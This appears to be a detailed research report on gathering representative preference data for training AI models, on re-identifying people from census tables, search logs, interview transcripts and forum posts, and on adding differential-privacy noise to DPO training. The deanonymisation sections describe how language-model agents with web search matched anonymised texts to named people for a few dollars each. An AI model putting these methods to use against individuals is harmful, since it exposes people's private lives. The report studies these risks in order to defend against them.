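Fixed questions leave people little room to explain their reasons. Anthropic therefore built an interviewer, a version of Claude that asks set questions and follows up on the answers. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes its first trial, with 1,250 professionals. In December 2025 the company invited Claude users to a 10- to 15-minute interview about what they want and fear from AI. Within a week, 80,508 people in 159 countries had taken part, in 70 languages. Claude then sorted their answers into categories.

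The most common hope was to do better work (19%), followed by personal growth and wellbeing (14%). The most common worry was unreliable answers (27%). Users didn't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists, and the average person raised 2.3 separate concerns. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Their chat logs would show that they used AI for support, but probably not that they feared depending on it.

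The interviews aren't representative, despite their number. Anthropic notes that the participants were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and that the interviewer asked about hopes first. Open questions also produce different figures from lists. Only 22% of interviewees brought up jobs and the economy, while 64% of Americans expressed some worry about job losses when the Public Record survey listed them. The two groups differ, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which reanalyses PRISM's open-ended answers, warns that people leave out qualities they take for granted.

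People may also misdescribe what they do. In the pilot, 65% of the professionals said AI mainly helped them with tasks rather than doing them on its own. In Claude's usage data, the share of such collaborative work was 47%. Anthropic points out that the two groups may differ, and that people may rework Claude's output after the chat ends.

Everyone interviewed had agreed to take part. Anthropic told users that it would use their answers for research, might publish them without identifying details, and would use the results to improve its models. But people who agree to an interview don't know what they will say. Users described a bereavement, a stay in a homeless shelter and nights under shelling. In a later analysis, Anthropic used Claude to infer people's occupations, often from passing remarks. Outsiders later identified some of the professionals in the pilot, who had agreed to have their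 transcripts published.

### From survey answers to training data

Social scientists have asked people about their values for decades. The World Values Survey, an academic project, puts largely the same multiple-choice questions to people around the world in waves that come every five to ten years, according to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026). A developer can't train a chatbot directly on a tick beside "family is very important". Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, turned such ticks into preference data as follows:

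1. They started from a joint release of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, with answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. Trained interviewers had questioned nationally representative samples, typically of at least 1,200 people per country, face to face.
2. They sorted the questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about what people ought to do. They dropped the rest, which covered beliefs about the world (whether elections are fair) and personal habits (how often someone attends religious services).
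3. They picked 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country on sex, age and education.
4. For each person and group of questions, they gave a language model the person's profile and answers. The model invented realistic requests to a chatbot, each with one reply that fitted the person's answers and one that took a contrasting view.
5. A second instruction expanded the replies to the length of normal chatbot answers. This produced about 500,000 triplets of the kind that DPO uses.

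They then trained a separate model for each of five countries and compared its answers to 900 dilemmas with an independent survey of managers' values. Training brought each model closer to its country's profile, cutting the error by 16% (Japan) to 28% (India). In a like-for-like test for India, triplets based on real survey respondents cut the error by 18%, compared with 7% for triplets based on invented people.

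However, the five trained models were much more alike than the countries are, and kept only about 18% of the variation between countries. Another training method kept 30%, so the data held more information than DPO extracted. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a model stereotypes its users if it gives each of them their country's average view.

A deeper weakness of the labels is that no respondent saw the two replies. If a woman told an interviewer that family matters more to her than leisure, the language model guessed what this implies for, say, a user deciding whether to move in with an ailing parent. The method respects her privacy better than reading her chats would, but she probably did not expect her answers to train a chatbot either.

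### A budget for 20 groups and 100 issues

Suppose a developer wants to know what each of 20 groups thinks about 100 issues, to within five percentage points. For a random sample of $n$ people from one group, the usual 95% margin of error on one question is at most

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}},$$

which falls to five points when $n$ is 385. Weighting raises the number needed. If it costs as much precision as it did in New York, the developer needs about a third more people, or 513. Twenty groups and 100 issues then require about 1.03 million answers.

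Few people will answer 100 questions carefully. If each answers 20, as in the YouGov study for Meta, the developer needs about 51,000 people, almost exactly the size of the Public Record survey. The table assumes one minute per answer:

| Design | Answers | People | Hours of paid time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate groups | 1.03 million | 51,000 | 17,000 |
| Five ways of dividing the population into four equal groups | 205,000 | 10,300 | 3,400 |
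| 20 separate groups, with all 2,000 estimates within five points | 4.7 million | 237,000 | 79,000 |

The second design needs fewer people because each person counts in five groups, for example by age, region, education, income and religion. The third allows for the chance that some estimates will fall outside the margin of error. With 2,000 separate estimates and a 95% margin of error of five points, up to about 100 will be off by more than five points. It takes about 4.6 times as many answers to make it 95% likely that every estimate is within five points.

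At PRISM's rate of £9 an hour, participants in the first design would earn about £154,000 in total. At the $28 to $90 an hour that Meta's raters received, they would earn between $480,000 and $1.5 million. Recruitment fees would add to this, as would comparisons of long answers, which take more than a minute each. Even so, these costs are within the range Lambert gives for serious collection from paid raters, so cost alone is a weak reason for a large AI company to read chats instead.

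Small groups are harder to sample. If each person answers 20 questions, the first design needs about 2,600 members of every group. For a group that includes one person in a thousand, the developer would have to screen about 2.6 million people. A national sample of 52,000 would contain only about 52 members of that group, too few to estimate their views to within 13 points. Quotas don't solve this if the panel has too few members of the group to fill them. The Public Record, for example, had a target of about 1,000 people in Alaska and got 232.

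No budget of this kind covers rare situations like the nurse's either. One way to address this is to ask people for principles and let the model apply them. In 2025, OpenAI gathered views from more than 1,000 people around the world, turned them into guidelines and used some of those guidelines to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It put off other changes and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. So a small sample can influence rules that apply to every conversation, though the company decides which suggestions to accept.

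Another reply is to have a language model estimate the missing answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests whether models can estimate the preferences of 267 people in Brazil from a sample of them, such as a random fifth (53 people). The study makes no claim about Brazilians in general. The method also needs personal data, because the prompts describe each participant's demographic traits.

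### People who decline, and profiles of those who don't

A margin of error accounts only for random sampling error, not for differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't. Weighting corrects for those differences only if panel members would answer like non-members of the same age, education and background. This may not hold for questions about privacy, since people who dislike handing over personal information are probably less likely to join a panel. A survey could then underestimate how many people object to surveillance, and recruiting more panel members wouldn't correct the figure.

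Crowdworkers are an even narrower group. Kirk and colleagues concede that their sample is disproportionately white, Western and educated, and entirely English-speaking. Face-to-face interviews like those in the World Values Survey reach people whom websites miss, but they cost more, and some people will still refuse. Chat logs include users who would turn down a survey, but a large dataset can also be badly skewed.

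Developers can't check or correct any of this without profiles. PRISM collected participants' age, gender, ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, and countries of birth and residence, though participants could decline to give any of these details. The published dataset links them to conversations about subjects such as abortion. Its terms forbid identifying participants, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that privacy risks remain. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) grouped 23,404 Prolific participants in the UK and the US by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, among other traits. Consent makes such files more legitimate than secretly compiled ones, but a leak would harm the participants just as much.

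A survey firm can keep respondents' names and give the developer only their answers and broad categories. The Public Record's weights, for example, used five traits, none of them religion or health. When many people judge the same prompts, as about 5,000 did for each prompt in the YouGov study for Meta, the firm can supply just rounded totals for each group. To learn later what young Catholics prefer, the developer would then need another survey or a more detailed table, which exposes people more. The developer could also add noise during training, and protecting everything a person contributed is easier when each person gives 20 answers instead of thousands.

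## Can people be identified in data without names?

A survey firm that shares its respondents' answers but withholds their names assumes that nobody can match the two. Adding noise or locking records in a secure centre reduces accuracy and detail for almost no benefit if the firm is right, but removing names protects very little if it is wrong. Researchers have tested the assumption on census tables, search queries, interviews and trained models, and whether it holds depends heavily on the kind of data.

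### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The largest test persuaded the Census Bureau to add noise to its data. Abowd, Adams and colleagues describe it in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023; final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, 2025). They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables from the 2010 census to try to reconstruct a record for each of 308.7 million people, with the person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

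Combining published tables quickly reveals a resident's record when a census block is tiny. One table shows that a certain block in South Dakota has a single resident, who is white. Another shows that this resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he isn't Hispanic. Each table contains only counts, but together they give his whole record. For larger blocks, the researchers used software that looks for a set of people who fit every published count.

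More than one set of records might fit the published tables. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that the number of possible reconstructions is practically infinite, and that each attaches different identities to the records. The Bureau's team had begun studying this problem in 2019, and calculated how much any two reconstructions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one reconstruction is possible, which anyone can check from the published tables. Across the country, at most 20.1% of records could differ between two reconstructions. These results use single years of age up to 21 and mostly five-year bands after that. The exact ages of people over 21 remain uncertain, so Muralidhar's objection still applies to them.

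The team then compared the rebuilt records with people's real answers. They found that 91.9% of the records matched on all five characteristics when ages were grouped, and 46.6% when exact ages were used. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the match rate with grouped ages fell to 74%, probably because the Bureau had concentrated its swapping on such blocks.

A rebuilt record has no name, so the team matched block, sex and age against two files that included names. The first combined data that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. Its quality was poor, with only 37% of its records agreeing with the census on the person, block, sex and age group. The second used names, addresses and ages from the census itself, to imitate an attacker with excellent information.

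The team counted a re-identification as confirmed if the named person appeared in the census in that block, with that sex and age, and the rebuilt record gave the right race and ethnicity. It confirmed 68.5 million people with the commercial data (24% of the people in that file) and 208.5 million with the census-quality data (76%).

### How much of this is luck

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, asked how many matches a random guesser would get. They were answering an earlier version of the experiment, in which 46.48% of rebuilt records matched a real person in the block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and populations, then drew combinations of age and sex at random. In 52.6% of cases, someone in the block had that combination. Giving everyone the commonest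 race and ethnicity in their block is right 77.8% of the time. Together,

$$0.526 \times 0.778 \approx 0.409,$$

so guessing would match about 40.9% of records, not far below the Bureau's figure.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well guessing works, because several guesses in the simulation can match the same real person, whereas the Bureau's procedure uses each person only once. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random draws got age and sex right in only 2.6% of cases, while the Bureau's attack got all four characteristics right in just over 20%. Ruggles and Van Riper explain the 20% as a one-in-five guess at the exact age within a five-year group. That is probably correct, but it implies that the tables had already revealed everything except the exact age.

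Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) show in *Escalation of Commitment* that simple subtraction, using a handful of tables, can rebuild the records of over 90% of the population if ages stay grouped. They infer that the Census Bureau must have known about the risk in 2010 and thought it small. So both sides now agree that the tables can be turned into records, but disagree about whether the records reveal anything about particular people.

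On that question the critics had a strong case against the original claims. Suppose ten women aged 22 to 24 live in a block, all of them white and non-Hispanic. The Bureau's procedure attaches ten names from the outside file to ten identical records, in any order, and then confirms all ten. But the names and addresses came from the outside file, and the tables added only that everyone in the group is white. Muralidhar and Ruggles calculate that only 17.4% of people are unique in their block by sex and age group. (The Bureau, which uses finer ages, puts it at 44%.)

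*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) simply guessed that everyone in a block belongs to its majority group. This "simple inference non-attack" did better than the Bureau's attack. In the Bureau's final version, the same holds for the commercial data, where guessing the most common group is right for 76.3 million people, about 8 million more than the attack.

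### People unlike their neighbours

Abowd and colleagues reply that national totals hide the people at risk. They ask what an attacker could have inferred about someone if that person's record had been missing from the census. In a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, an attacker would still correctly guess a white resident's race if that resident's record were missing. If the Asian resident's record were missing, nothing in the tables would suggest that any Asian person lived there, and the attacker would guess her race wrong. An attacker who gets her race right when her record is included must therefore have learned it from her own answer.

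They therefore picked out people whose race or ethnicity differs from the commonest in their block, who are the only ones there of their sex and age group, and whose block has just one possible reconstruction. The table gives the percentage of attempted identifications that were right:

| People and attacker's data | Attack | Guessing the commonest group | Guessing in proportion to the block's mix |
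|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, census-quality data | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Unlike their neighbours, commercial data | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Unlike their neighbours, census-quality data | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

Luck explains very little of the attack's success against people unlike their neighbours. When the team ran the 2020 noise method on the 2010 data, the success rate for this group fell to about 22%, roughly what proportional guessing achieves. The rate stayed above 75% when the team swapped half of all homes.

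The group is small, however. The paper's abstract gives its size as 3.4 million people, but the attack correctly identified 2.3 million of them (0.7% of the population) with census-quality data and 560,000 (0.2%) with commercial data. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis, 2025) puts the share at 0.3%, which matches the size of this group in the commercial files. A weaker threat affects about 24 million people who differ from their neighbours and live in blocks of under 100 people, where the attack was right more than half the time.

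A real outsider using the commercial data would also be right less than 95% of the time. The 95% figure covers only people whose address in those files agreed with the census, and an outsider couldn't tell which people those were. Even when the team matched the commercial files to the confidential census records, only 49% of all matches were right. Ruggles argues that an attacker who found so many errors would give up. Abowd has suggested that the attacker could check some matches by fieldwork, and better commercial data existed by 2020.

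The Bureau has shown that its 2010 tables exposed some people through their own answers, and that the noise it added largely stopped this. Critics have shown that the early headline figures mostly measured how alike neighbours are. They also point out that nobody has documented an outsider re-identifying anyone from published US census tables. Race is also often visible without the tables. Abowd and colleagues warn that other tables could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child. However, the Bureau has not published a reconstruction of family relationships, and Muralidhar and Ruggles doubt that those tables narrow the possibilities enough.

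Whether 0.2% is a small danger depends on whether one considers the average person or the few most at risk. Francis, one of the experiment's critics, argues that average accuracy is a bad guide because many attacks fail on most people but succeed almost perfectly on a handful. In the best-known attack on film ratings, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov tried to find 50 people in data that Netflix had released without names, and were very confident that they had found two. Francis tested a measure that accounts for such cases, and it rated as dangerous more than a quarter of attacks that an older measure had rated safe.

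### Search histories

In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Journalists soon identified one woman from her searches.

A much larger test appeared in November 2026. The European Union requires Google to share search data with competitors, including companies that build chatbots with search functions, and the European Commission has specified how Google must anonymise it. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could still be identified. They chose 98,501 named people in six countries, many of whom had attended conferences or sports events, and built profiles of them from public sources such as event programmes and online biographies. They then looked for these people's searches in a sample of the data.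 Google, which knew the true answers, checked every suspected match.

D'Entremont and colleagues found 0.094% of their targets, or about 93 people. This was below the 0.47% limit they had set beforehand for an insignificant risk, although one region exceeded it. The limit takes account of the contracts and security controls that recipients must accept. The overall risk exceeded the limit only under some strong assumptions, such as counting every uncertain match as correct, and they draw no firm conclusions from those cases. Each verified match took about three hours of work and cost €105, which they consider too cheap to deter anyone.

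The team had real targets and someone could confirm the results, so this test is the best evidence that a company can make a large behavioural dataset fairly safe against strangers. The finding does not transfer easily to chat logs, because a chat usually contains far more about its author than a search query does. The test also assumed that Google's software would catch nearly all names and other direct identifiers, and the Commission's rules protect only the person who typed the query. Someone who searches for a neighbour's name and an illness may expose the neighbour, and the nurse could expose a patient by asking a chatbot about a difficult shift.

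### Interviews and forum posts

In December 2025, Anthropic published the transcripts of its pilot interviews with 1,250 professionals after removing some details. The AI interviewer had asked the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) picked out the 24 scientists who mentioned published work and had a language model with web search look for publications that fitted their descriptions. Li checked the model's seven most confident matches by hand and accepted six.

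Not all six matches identify a single person. A match to a thesis does, because a thesis has one author, but a match to a paper with five authors only narrows the search to five people. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li expects more of the scientists to become identifiable as they publish the work they described and as models improve.

The interviews contained things that scientists might not want colleagues to read, such as doubts about their own technical skills, criticism of collaborators, and uses of AI that a journal or employer might forbid. Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release and asked it to take the data down. Anthropic answered that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By early January it had clarified this in the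 dataset's description but had done nothing else.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with their own system on the 33 scientists who had talked about past research. The system named 11, and the team judged nine of these to be right, or 27% of the 33 and 7% of all 125 scientists. The other two transcripts contradicted the academic profiles in some details. Neither Li nor this team had a list of the participants, so both results depend on human judgment. Scientists are also unusually easy to find because, unlike most hospital nurses, they publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names.

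Lermen and colleagues tested the method on people who had already identified themselves, so that they could check its answers. Some users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, link from their account to their LinkedIn profile, an online CV. The team collected 987 such profiles and had a language model remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the matching accounts. The method then had to match each profile to the right account among about 89,000. One model summarised what each account revealed, a search picked out similar summaries, and other models compared the candidates and gave an answer only when their confidence was high enough.

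The team measured precision, the share of the attack's answers that are right, and recall, the share of people it correctly finds. At 99% precision, the new attack had a recall of 45.1%, compared with 0.1% for an adapted version of the Netflix method. Most of the gain came from having a model reason about the candidates, since only searching for similar summaries reached 4.4%.

The 45.1% figure may well be too high for people who want to stay anonymous. Users who link a forum account to their CV are not hiding, and they probably write more freely about their jobs. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the attack should make no more false matches on ordinary accounts than it did in the test. That claim is less certain, because everyone in the test had an account to find, and any match would be false for a person who has no account on the site.

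The team examined that problem separately, using Reddit users whose histories they had split in two, with a year's gap between the halves. Even when only one user in 10,000 had a second half to find, they estimate that a simpler version of the attack would find about 9% of those who did, with 90% of its matches correct. But two halves of one account resemble each other more than someone's public and secret accounts would, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how often the attack would identify a cautious user. There is stronger evidence that identifying people has become cheaper, since each attempt cost between $1 and $4 in the team's experiments with a model that searched the web.

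### What a trained model reveals

Even if a developer keeps the records private and releases only the model trained on them, an attacker can use membership inference to test whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker who has the nurse's question and both answers can compare the probabilities the model gives those answers before and after DPO. An unusually large shift towards answer A suggests that her record was in the data and that she chose A.

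*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained with DPO were more vulnerable to this attack than models trained with RLHF. A likely reason is that in RLHF the labels affect the language model only through the reward model, which makes any single choice harder to detect.

This attack requires the nurse's question, so the attacker already knows about the lithium and might learn only which answer she chose. Her choice is hard to infer if many people judged the same two answers, because a model trained on 600 votes for A and 400 for B would be almost the same without her vote. The danger is greatest when people write their own prompts and each prompt has one rater.

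Another kind of attack recovers facts about groups. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (October 2026), Qi, Wang and Wang fine-tuned a language model on regional average answers to the World Values Survey. An attacker with full access to the model's parameters then tried to tell which region a given set of answers came from. They report a high probability of success, but show it as a curve and don't give a number.

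They also acknowledge that the attack works on groups and does not identify individual records. Each training label was an average over many respondents, so leaving one out would change the model little or not at all. By the test the Census Bureau applied to people unlike their neighbours, the attack therefore reveals almost nothing about any one respondent.

Facts about a group can still hurt its members, as with the smoker whose insurance premium rises, and noise that hides one person's contribution does not prevent this harm. To prevent it, the developer would have to avoid learning or revealing what, say, Catholics in one region think, but the reason for collecting representative preference data is to find out what groups think. A group may have good grounds to object to the study's purpose, and better anonymisation would not address that objection.

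### Labels, profiles and free text

Preference labels alone are the least likely to identify someone. A stranger can't tell who chose A, then B, then A again unless the same person's choices also appear somewhere under their name. Film ratings could be used to identify people because people post their opinions of films on public sites, but hardly anyone posts their choices between chatbot answers.

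People are easier to identify from long lists of opinions than from short ones. Lermen and colleagues also tried to link people's comments in Reddit's main film forum to their comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of people who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. A professional rater who judged the same prompts for two developers could be recognised in a similar way, and if one developer had the rater's name, the other's records of that rater would no longer be anonymous.

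Adding a profile greatly increases the risk of identification, and the more detailed the profile, the greater the increase. Suppose the nurse's postcode covers 20,000 people, half of them women. If 1.3% of the women are 47, that leaves 130. If 4% of those are nurses, about five remain, and if one in five is Catholic, the profile fits one person. Replacing her postcode with her state and her age with a ten-year band would make the profile fit thousands of people.

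A survey also offers some protection that a census cannot, because it leaves most people out. A sample of 1,500 raters may include just one 47-year-old Catholic nurse while the country has thousands, so an attacker who finds her record can't tell which of them it belongs to. This protection disappears if the attacker knows she took part, perhaps because she mentioned it at work.

Free text is the type of data most exposed to re-identification. It often contains the facts that a profile would, along with events that happened to very few people, and for a few dollars a language model can now turn these details into a web search. Removing names doesn't help much when the story is distinctive, as it was in the scientists' interviews. Plenty of text is harmless, including most requests to fix a spreadsheet, but a developer can't easily tell in advance which combination of remarks will identify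 someone.

The attackers in the search, interview and forum tests were also strangers working mostly from public information. A colleague who knows that the nurse takes lithium and works at a hospital facing a strike could recognise her question without any software. The 0.094% success rate on Google's data is therefore much more reassuring about mass attacks by outsiders than about a manager or former husband with access to the logs.

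Surveys that use invented prompts and store only broad categories about respondents avoid most of this risk, because their data contain very little that a stranger or a colleague could use to recognise someone.

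## How much accuracy does noise cost in preference training?

Even a survey with invented prompts records which answers people chose, and those choices can hint at their politics or religion. A developer can hide the choices by adding noise, as the Census Bureau did with its counts. Researchers can calculate the resulting loss of precision in advance for a single two-way question, but they have to measure the loss for a whole training run. Their results range from a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy to the loss of nearly everything a model could learn from the labels. Most of that variation comes from where the developer adds the noise and whether it has to protect one label, one record or one person.

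### Flipping choices at random

Randomized response, the method Warner designed for interviewers, also works for a choice between two answers. The person's device reports the true choice with probability $p$ and the opposite choice otherwise, where

$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

At an epsilon of 1, $p$ is about 0.73. If a share $\theta$ of people truly prefer answer A, the expected share of reports for A is

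$$q = p\,\theta + (1-p)(1-\theta).$$

The developer knows $p$ and observes $q$, give or take chance, so it can solve for the true share:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{q-(1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

In the county survey on assisted dying, random flips at an epsilon of 1 would reduce the number of yes answers from 600 to about 546 out of 1,000. Subtracting the flip probability, 0.269, from the observed share, 0.546, and dividing by 0.462 recovers the true 60%.

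The correction removes the bias but magnifies the effects of chance. Dividing by 0.462 makes any random error in the recorded share about 2.16 times as large, and the survey's margin of error grows from 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of answers, so the developer needs $2.16^2$, or about 4.7, times as many answers to get the original precision back. In general the factor is

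$$\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)^2.$$

| Epsilon per label | Chance that the report is true | Labels needed to replace one true label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 401 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 16.7 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.08 |

At an epsilon of 1, the survey of 20 groups on 100 issues would need about 4.8 million answers instead of 1.03 million. These factors apply when opinion is evenly split. If 90% of people agree, true answers vary little but the flips add the same uncertainty, so at an epsilon of 1 the survey needs about 11 times as many answers as it would without them.

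Some developers may skip the correction and train on the flipped labels. At an epsilon of 1, a 90% majority then looks like a 68% majority. A reward model fitted to these labels would learn a difference of 0.78 between the two answers' scores, instead of the 2.2 it would learn from the true labels. It would still rank the popular answer first but greatly understate how much people prefer it.

### Labels, totals and gradients

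If each label is flipped at random, the developer doesn't need the true choices. If people trust someone to hold those choices, the holder can add noise to the total instead, which reduces accuracy far less. At an epsilon of 1, standard noise would typically change the county survey's count of 600 by one or two people, so the margin of error would stay at about 3.0 points. Adding noise to the total doesn't help with records like the nurse's, because only one person judged the answers.

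Developers can also add noise during training. At each step, the training program computes each example's gradient, a list of the changes to the model's parameters that would make it fit that example better. The usual private method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each gradient, sums the gradients and adds a random number to every entry in the sum. An example affects the model only through its gradient, so this protects the prompt and the answers as well as the label. But a model with three billion parameters receives three billion random numbers at every step, and together they can outweigh what the examples have in common.

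Most of that noise is unnecessary if only the label is secret, as Jiang and colleagues show for DPO. Let $v$ be the direction of parameter change that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. An ordinary DPO step moves the parameters along $v$ by an amount proportional to $\psi$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model still favours the rejected answer. If the person had chosen the other answer, the step would use the same $v$ but replace $\psi$ with $\psi-1$. The label therefore affects only the number multiplying $v$, so hiding the label requires adding noise only to that number.

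This saving relies on the text being public, which isn't true of records like the nurse's. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) therefore protects the whole record, including the prompt.

Label protection can even make a model train more heavily on private text. Before DPO, developers usually train the model on the preferred answers, which would reveal the choices without noise. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by training equally on the preferred and rejected answers. This works well for public text, but with the nurse's record, the model would train without noise on two answers to a question about lithium, both of which might mention the drug. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the preference is not enough when prompts or answers are sensitive.

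### PrivDPO

Their method, PrivDPO, appeared in August 2026. In place of $\psi$ it uses one of two numbers, chosen at random:

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},\\[2ex] \psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At the start of training, $\psi$ is 0.5. With an epsilon of 1, the nurse's record pushes the model towards answer A with a strength of 1.08 in 73% of cases, and towards answer B with equal strength in the other 27%. The average push is 0.5 towards A, the same as without noise. Each training step averages 64 records, so many of the wrong pushes cancel out.

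A developer can do this by multiplying each record's loss by a random weight, which adds almost no training time. In the same tests, DP-SGD took six times as long as ordinary DPO on a three-billion-parameter model and ran out of memory on larger ones.

Jiang and colleagues present PrivDPO as an alternative to flipping labels, but it is mathematically the same as flipping them and then correcting for the flips. The corrected step takes $p$ times the step for the reported label, subtracts $1-p$ times the step for the opposite label, and divides by $2p-1$. When the report is true, this gives

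$$\frac{p\,\psi-(1-p)(\psi-1)}{2p-1}=\psi+\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},$$

and a false report gives the other number in the same way. Zhang and colleagues use a loss with this correction for reward models, and credit the idea to earlier work.

The equivalence means that people's own devices could flip the labels and the developer would get the same results without ever seeing the true ones. Flipping each label only once would also allow longer training. PrivDPO draws new noise whenever it uses a record, so its guarantee covers one pass through the data, and a second pass would double epsilon. A developer who kept only the flipped labels could make any number of passes without increasing epsilon.

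The main test used about 161,000 comparisons from the dataset Bai and colleagues released in 2022. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the answer the rater had chosen, in comparisons it had not trained on. Guessing would score 50%. The team applied the Duchi and Piecewise methods, which are general ways of adding noise to a number within a range, to $\psi$.

| Method | Epsilon | Pythia (2.8 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
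|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, uncorrected | 0.5 | 54.6% | 58.6% | 59.0% |
| Duchi | 0.5 | 55.3% | 56.9% | 56.6% |
| Piecewise | 0.5 | 53.6% | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| PrivDPO | 0.5 | 56.9% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| Flipped labels, uncorrected | 1 | 58.8% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Duchi | 1 | 56.7% | 59.5% | 60.9% |
| Piecewise | 1 | 56.1% | 59.2% | 60.6% |
| PrivDPO | 1 | 59.8% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | no limit | 62.5% | 64.8% | 66.2% |

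At an epsilon of 1, PrivDPO was 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary DPO. Most results come from a single run, and preliminary repeats varied by about one point, so the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance. At an epsilon of 0.5, the gap was 5.1 to 5.6 points. That is large relative to ordinary DPO's margin over guessing, which was only 12 to 16 points, probably in part because raters disagree so much. With Llama, PrivDPO kept about two-thirds of DPO's improvement over guessing at an epsilon of 0.5 and about nine-tenths at an epsilon of 1.

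This result is better than the loss of information might suggest. By the formula for randomized response, 161,000 labels carry about as much information as 34,000 true ones at an epsilon of 1, and fewer than 10,000 at 0.5. Training apparently required far fewer labels than were available. A developer with only 10,000 labels should expect to lose much more accuracy.

Training on uncorrected flipped labels had the effect the arithmetic predicts. At an epsilon of 1, Llama still ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, but its average reward margin, the gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers, was 0.14, compared with 0.36 for PrivDPO and 0.49 for ordinary DPO. PrivDPO's lead over the uncorrected method therefore shows the value of the correction.

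The difference also showed in the models' answers, which GPT-4.1 compared. At an epsilon of 0.5, it preferred PrivDPO's answers to the uncorrected method's 58% to 70% of the time, and to ordinary DPO's 40% to 49% of the time.

PrivDPO also worked on much larger models. At an epsilon of 0.5, Qwen2.5 scored 59.4% with 3 billion parameters, 63.2% with 7 billion, 65.6% with 14 billion and 65.2% with 32 billion. These results show that private training is practical at that scale, but Jiang and colleagues give no ordinary DPO scores for the larger sizes, so the accuracy lost to noise there is unknown.

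They also tested how well the noise protected people's choices by having an attacker guess them from the trained model. Ordinary DPO improved the attacker's guesses by 7 to 10 points more on training records than on new ones, a sign that the model had memorised individual choices. With PrivDPO at an epsilon of 0.5, the difference was below one point on all three datasets. The attack was simple, but the privacy guarantee also limits what a better one could learn about a single choice.

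DP-SGD did far worse, even with a much weaker guarantee. At an epsilon of 16, Qwen2.5 scored 55%, compared with about 64% for ordinary DPO, and its reward margin was close to zero. DP-SGD was also protecting the prompts and answers, so it is unfair to compare it with a method that protects only the label. Still, the result shows that protecting the whole record while training a whole language model can greatly reduce accuracy.

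### Noise in the World Values Survey

In October 2026, Qi and colleagues compared the effects of adding noise to labels, to their aggregation and to gradients, using the same survey data. They took 94 questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion, democracy and gender equality, and had a language model reword each one 20 times. They used 1,500 of the resulting items for training and 380 for testing, and kept all versions of a question in the same set. Each item's label was the median answer of a group of respondents. A model then predicted the median answers to questions it had not trained on.

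The table gives the best results for Qwen3.5, a model with nine billion parameters. An error of 0.1 means the predictions were off by a tenth of the answer scale on average.

| Where the noise went | Lowest error | Epsilon at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.092 | no limit |
| Labels (randomized response) | 0.089 | 16 |
| Aggregation of answers | 0.129 | 32 |
| Gradients (DP-SGD) | 0.145 | 513 |

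Randomized response appears to win easily and even to beat training without noise. But at an epsilon of 16 it adds essentially no noise. For a question with four options, the chance of changing the label is

$$\frac{3}{e^{\varepsilon}+3}.$$

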